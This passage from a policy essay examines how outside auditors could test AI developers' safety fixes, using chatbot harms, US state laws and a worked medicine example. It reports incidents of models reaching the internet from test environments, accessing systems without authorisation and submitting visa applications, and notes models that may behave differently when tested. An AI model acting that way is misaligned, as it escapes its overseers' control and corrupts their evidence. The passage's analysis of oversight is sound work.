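OpenAI published percentage falls in undesirable answers in real use, but not how common those answers were before or after. It estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or 1.2 million of about 800 million at the time, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. To use two invented rates, if each person has one such conversation a week and 10% of the conversations got an undesirable answer before the update, a 65% fall leaves about 42,000 undesirable answers a week. If the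 earlier rate was 1%, it leaves about 4,200. OpenAI warned that because such conversations are so rare, small differences in how it detects them can change the figures considerably.

Outsiders can check only part of this, because they can send the model their own test conversations but can't see or sample real ones. OpenAI also wrote the definitions and chose the clinicians. Steven Adler, who once led product safety work at the company, argued in *I Led Product Safety at OpenAI. Don’t Trust Its Claims About ‘Erotica.’* (2025) that it should publish comparable figures over time and not expect people to take its word. None of the three measures covers what happened to users afterwards, so they can't show whether answers that satisfied the clinicians helped the people who read them.

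How testers access a model can complicate such checks, as one outside test shows. For *The Illusion of AI Safety* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate sent 120 prompts about suicide, eating disorders and drugs to two OpenAI models. It judged 53% of GPT-5's answers harmful, compared with 43% of GPT-4o's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI objected that the test predated its October improvements and used the developer interface, which lacks some of ChatGPT's safeguards. That is a fair defence of ChatGPT, but it also means that people using other companies' apps built on the same model could not count on those safeguards.

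Retraining didn't immediately reach every ChatGPT user either, because paying users could still choose GPT-4o until February 2026. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users were choosing it each day by then, but given ChatGPT's size that meant several hundred thousand people. OpenAI had begun to pass sensitive conversations from older models to safer ones, which may have protected many of these users, as long as the system detected their distress.

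Lawmakers have mostly required changes they can see. Since January 2026, California's SB 243 has required companies that run companion chatbots, which are designed for social relationships, to remind users they know are minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. The reminder must appear at least every three hours, so a teenager who talks to a chatbot for two hours every night might never see it. The law also requires companies to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and, from July 2027, to report how many times they referred someone to a crisis service. That number could rise because the chatbot recognises distress better or because more of its users are in distress.

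Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida had done so in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe even though it encouraged delusions and in some cases assisted suicide or failed to discourage it, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* in Tech Policy Press. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". If the cases reach the stage where each side must hand over documents, the states could ask how many people use the parental controls and request the rates used to calculate the 65% and 80% falls. Similar litigation revealed TikTok's internal figures on its daily reminder.

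## What should an audit of a frontier AI developer test?

An auditor with access to a developer's records could ask for take-up figures and failure rates without a lawsuit. Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest AI developers from 2028, and six companies have promised the White House they will hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. What those auditors will test is still largely undecided.

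### What the laws and promises require

Three American states have passed similar laws. Their main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires these companies to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments. They must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

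The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is nearly the same as California's law. Developers must describe "in detail" how they "handle" each subject in the framework, whereas California requires them to describe only how they "approach" it. A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. Neither state requires an audit, although early proposals in both did, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

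Illinois kept the audit requirement. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that an independent auditor must report each year on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, and must assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy. The version of the bill that the state senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as under the DSA, but can't make the fee depend on the result.

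The EU's AI Act also sets duties for the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Under that chapter, companies test their models for risks such as loss of control, cyberattacks and help with weapons, and report the results to the Commission. Companies also bring in independent evaluators unless they can't find qualified ones or the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed.

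The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements and that President Trump called it morally binding. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that "super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Each company promises internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee all of this.

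| Source | Date | Outside check | What it mainly examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None | Documents |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | None | Documents |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Yearly audit | Procedures |
| EU code of practice | Published July 2025, voluntary | Evaluators for many new models | Documents and model behaviour |
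| White House accord | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026, voluntary | Auditor or evaluator | Procedures, perhaps behaviour |

The last entry is uncertain because of the accord's wording. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". One of those controls should ensure that models don't hack into other systems. An auditor could test whether models still do this, or only confirm that the monitoring software is switched on.

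### Who sets the standard?

All five arrangements let developers write much of the standard themselves. A company could define a lenient threshold for dangerous capabilities, follow it and pass an Illinois audit, much as platforms passed DSA audits using their own definitions of "easily accessible". A published threshold is still better than none, because outsiders can criticise it and compare it with other companies' thresholds.

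The accord's timetable makes this problem worse. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies must hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 but have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place, with no deadline for the auditor to finish. They will therefore choose auditors before deciding what those auditors will check. Auditors might use that month to press for better standards, though an auditor who helps write a standard is less independent when judging it.

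The state laws also cover a narrow range of harms. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A chatbot that gave a thousand people dangerous advice in separate conversations would fall outside this definition. Grok's sexualised images and ChatGPT's answers to people in distress would very likely fall outside it too.

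Legislators had reason to start with catastrophes, because nobody can compensate for them afterwards and lawsuits already give companies some incentive to avoid ordinary harms. But an auditor who checks only the state requirements will miss the failures that most users are likely to encounter.

### Proposals for deeper audits

The reporters tested Grok by sending it requests. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that a proper audit needs more access than that. An auditor with access to the weights can calculate which changes to a request are most likely to get past the model's safeguards, instead of guessing. The auditor can also retrain a copy slightly to see whether an ability that the developer claims to have removed comes back. The paper also recommends that auditors see documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.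 The test results may be the most useful of these for judging a fix, as they were for TikTok's daily reminder.

*Auditing Large Language Models* (2023), by Jakob Mökander and colleagues, proposes separate audits of the developer's governance, the model, and the applications that companies build on it. The Illinois audit mainly covers governance. Only an audit of applications would reveal a problem such as Grok's, where the same request could fail on X and succeed in the app.

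The most detailed recent proposal is *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and a large group of co-authors. They want outside auditors to verify developers' safety and security claims using deep, secure access to non-public information, and they propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and take some of what the company tells them on trust. At the highest, they verify the company's claims continuously, with methods that should work even if it tries to deceive them. Brundage and his co-authors consider the lowest level a suitable baseline and the second a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, while the top two need further research.

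These levels would help with a weakness of the DSA audits, in which several firms promised "reasonable assurance" after doing very different tests. But the levels rate only how sure an auditor is that a claim is true, so the choice of claim matters as much as the level of assurance. An auditor could be completely certain that every answer carries a warning label without knowing whether the answers had become safer.

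### Six tests for a fix

The evidence from platforms suggests that an auditor should do six things after a developer agrees to fix a problem. DSA auditors have rarely done any of them.

1. Name the outcome and the target before the developer makes the change, as the US housing settlement did for Meta's ads. Otherwise, the developer can report whichever figure happened to improve.
2. Measure the outcome before and after, with a comparison. Developers usually keep old versions of a model, so an auditor can send the same questions to the old and new versions on the same day.
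3. Test every version that people can use, in each product where they can use it, as well as the models that the developer's own staff use.
4. Ask for records that only the developer has. These include the take-up of each optional control, the results of A/B tests (experiments that give a change to a random group of users), and any guardrail metric the change had to satisfy.
5. Record whether each remedy changed the interface, a default, a filter or the model's training.
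6. Repeat the measurement after later updates.

### A worked example

Suppose an auditor finds that a chatbot sometimes gives unsafe answers about medicines, such as telling people they can combine two drugs that interact dangerously. Pharmacists write 2,000 realistic questions and grade the chatbot's answers, and 6% are unsafe. (The figures in this example are invented.)

People ask the model 10 million such questions a week, 7 million of them in the developer's own app and 3 million in other companies' products. If the test questions are typical, the model gives about 600,000 unsafe answers a week. The auditor and the developer agree on a target of at most 2% unsafe answers in every product and every version. The developer then considers three remedies.

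| Remedy | Level | Unsafe rate in own app | Unsafe rate in other products | Unsafe answers a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 6% | 6% | 600,000 |
| Warning label in the app | Interface | 6% | 6% | 600,000 |
| Filter in the app | Filter | 1.2% | 6% | 264,000 |
| Retraining | Training | 1% | 2.7% | 150,000 |

The label is a line of text advising people to check with a pharmacist. A compliance audit would pass the label, but the model still gives as many unsafe answers as before. In the developer's A/B test, the label led 5% of people who received an unsafe answer to check before acting. That protects 21,000 people a week, or 3.5% of those at risk, which is worthwhile for such a small change but far short of the target.

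The filter catches 80% of unsafe answers before users of the app see them. An auditor who tested only the app would measure an unsafe-answer rate of 1.2% and conclude that the developer had met the target. An auditor who tested the other companies' products would find no change there. The filter also blocks 2% of safe answers, so about 130,000 people a week don't get information they could have used. Some will rephrase the question, and others will ask a different chatbot that may be no safer.

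The developer's records might show that it had also tested a stricter filter. Suppose this version caught 95% of unsafe answers in the app, but people sent 4% fewer messages, so the developer released the weaker one. The decision to protect the guardrail metric would then account for 63,000 of the remaining unsafe answers a week. Outsiders couldn't discover this by asking the chatbot questions. The developer might have a good defence, such as that the stricter filter also blocked far more safe answers.

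Retraining lowers the unsafe rate to 1% wherever people use the new version. But some of the other companies stay on the old one because they have built and tested their products around it. If those products receive 1 million of the 10 million questions, they produce 60,000 of the remaining 150,000 unsafe answers. The average across all products is 1.5%, which would meet a target set for the average. The developer still misses the agreed target because the old version remains at 6%. It could meet the target by withdrawing the old version or by giving a filter to the companies that use it.

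The auditor needs a much smaller sample here than researchers need to detect the effect of a little-used switch on a feed. With 2,000 questions, a measured rate of 6% means the true rate is probably between 5% and 7.1%, and a measured rate of 1% means it is probably between 0.6% and 1.5%, so chance can't plausibly explain the difference. The graders should not know which version produced each answer, since they might grade the one they expect to be better more leniently.

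It would help to explain the improvement if the pharmacists also tested a subject where the developer did not try to make answers safer, such as food allergies. If unsafe answers about allergies fell just as much, the new version is probably better in general, and the training on medicines may have added little. If they rose, the retraining may have made another problem worse. Users benefit from safer answers whatever the cause, but a regulator needs to know the cause before requiring other developers to use the same remedy.

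Six months later the developer releases another version, trained partly on users' ratings. If users prefer confident answers, the unsafe rate might rise again to 3%. That would mean about 200,000 more unsafe answers a week than at 1%, and a yearly audit might not detect the rise for months. Running the 2,000 questions before each release would detect it.

Even a full set of good results would not show how many people took a dangerous combination of drugs. Researchers would need medical records or reports from poison centres to find out.

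### Models in use inside the company

An audit of a frontier AI developer also has to cover internal use, because AI models can now cause harm while developers are still testing them. A ranking model, by contrast, does little harm before a platform shows its results to users.

Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that a State Department spokesman said in October 2026 that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing, and that this incident led to the first action by the White House's AI task force.

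The state laws probably would not have required the companies to report these incidents as "critical safety incidents". Most of the categories require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The laws do require regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but the developer writes them and the public doesn't see them.

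An auditor could track how often models reach systems they shouldn't, but a simple count would be misleading, because better monitoring finds more cases. To correct for this, the auditor's staff could stage some breaches themselves and measure what share the monitoring detects. Suppose it detects 60% of staged breaches and 12 real ones in the quarter before a fix, then 90% and 15 in the quarter after. The estimated number of real breaches falls from 20 (12 ÷ 0.6) to about 17 (15 ÷ 0.9), even though the company recorded more. With numbers this small, the fall could be chance. The estimate also assumes that staged and real breaches are equally easy to detect, which may not be true.

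### Where the comparison with platforms breaks down

In some respects AI developers can fix problems more easily than platforms can, because a fix made by retraining doesn't depend on take-up. In the earlier formula, p is 1 for everyone on the new version, so the total effect depends on how well the training worked and how quickly people switch to it.

The developer may also have less to lose than a platform that makes its feed less compelling. It probably won't lose many customers if its chatbot stops giving dangerous advice about medicines. Reducing harm conflicts more with keeping users engaged in the case of flattery and emotional reliance, because the behaviour that harms some users may also be what keeps them talking, so auditors should examine guardrail metrics most closely there.

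AI developers are also harder to audit because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Good test results are therefore weaker evidence about ordinary use than they would be for a feed.

Averages are also a poor guide to rare, severe harms. When a test finds no failures in n attempts, the highest plausible failure rate is about 3 ÷ n, by a standard rule. If the pharmacists found no unsafe answers in 2,000, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15%, or 15,000 answers a week. If a harm is so severe that even one case in 10 million is too many, an auditor would need about 30 million clean results.

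Averages mislead even more when somebody is trying to make the model fail. Suppose a safeguard stops 99% of requests for help with a weapon. If each attempt is independent, a person who tries 300 different wordings has a 95% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.99^300). The auditor therefore has to find out whether skilled people with plenty of time can get dangerous help at all. This test needs experts and probably the deeper access that Casper and colleagues recommend.

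Before-and-after comparisons don't work for catastrophes either, because ideally none will have happened before the fix. An auditor can still test the steps that could lead to one, for example by measuring how long experts take to defeat a safeguard or what share of staged breaches the monitoring detects. How closely those measures track the real risk is a matter of judgement.

### Cost, secrecy and gaming

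Repeated testing is expensive, but the expense looks manageable for common harms. If two pharmacists grade each answer and each takes two minutes, testing the app, the other products on the new version and the products on the old version takes about 400 hours, a small fraction of the time Meta's staff spent on its first DSA audit. Tests for weapons or cyberattacks cost far more because few people are qualified to run them. The state laws limit the burden on smaller companies by applying the audit and the fullest reporting duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

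The need for secrecy is a more serious problem. Stolen weights could let a criminal or a foreign government run the model without safeguards, and a published list of requests that get past a filter would help people misuse it. Under the version that the Illinois senate passed, a developer can make auditors work on its premises, restrict their notes and require confidentiality. Those rules let an auditor look closely while keeping the secrets protected. However, developers can also redact the report to protect trade secrets, which might hide an embarrassing failure rate. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the failure rates for ordinary harms, such as unsafe advice about medicines, and send the details of dangerous weaknesses only to the government.

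Developers can also game an outcome target. The easiest way to eliminate unsafe answers about medicines is to refuse every question about them, which would leave many people worse off. The auditor therefore also needs to limit how many safe questions the chatbot refuses. A developer might also train the model on the test questions. To catch this, the auditor can keep half of the questions secret. If the unsafe rate is 1% on questions the developer has seen and 4% on those it hasn't, the model has mostly learned how to answer the specific questions the developer saw.

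These precautions would not prevent all gaming. Developers will argue for narrow definitions of "unsafe", and a target for medicines may draw staff away from problems that nobody measures. Regulators could reduce the second risk by changing some of the subjects each year without notice, although they would then have less data for comparing years.

### What procedural audits can catch

Some important protections have no outcome to measure until they fail. A developer with poor security may look like one with good security until somebody steals its weights. An auditor can tell them apart beforehand only by checking who can copy the weights, whether the company records access and how it responds to a staged attack. The auditor also needs to know whether the safety team can stop a release, which questioning the chatbot would not reveal.

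Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes independent verification as a significant step beyond documents that developers write about themselves. This is fair for security and release control, provided auditors watch the procedures working and don't just read about them. For harms that happen thousands of times a week, auditors can measure the outcomes, which is more informative than checking procedures.

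An audit can also combine the two approaches. A developer could commit in its framework to running a fixed set of cyberattack tests before every release and to withholding any model that scores above a stated limit. From 2028, its Illinois auditor would have to check whether it had run the tests and kept to the limit. The law lets the developer choose the limit, but anyone reading the framework could see how strict it was.
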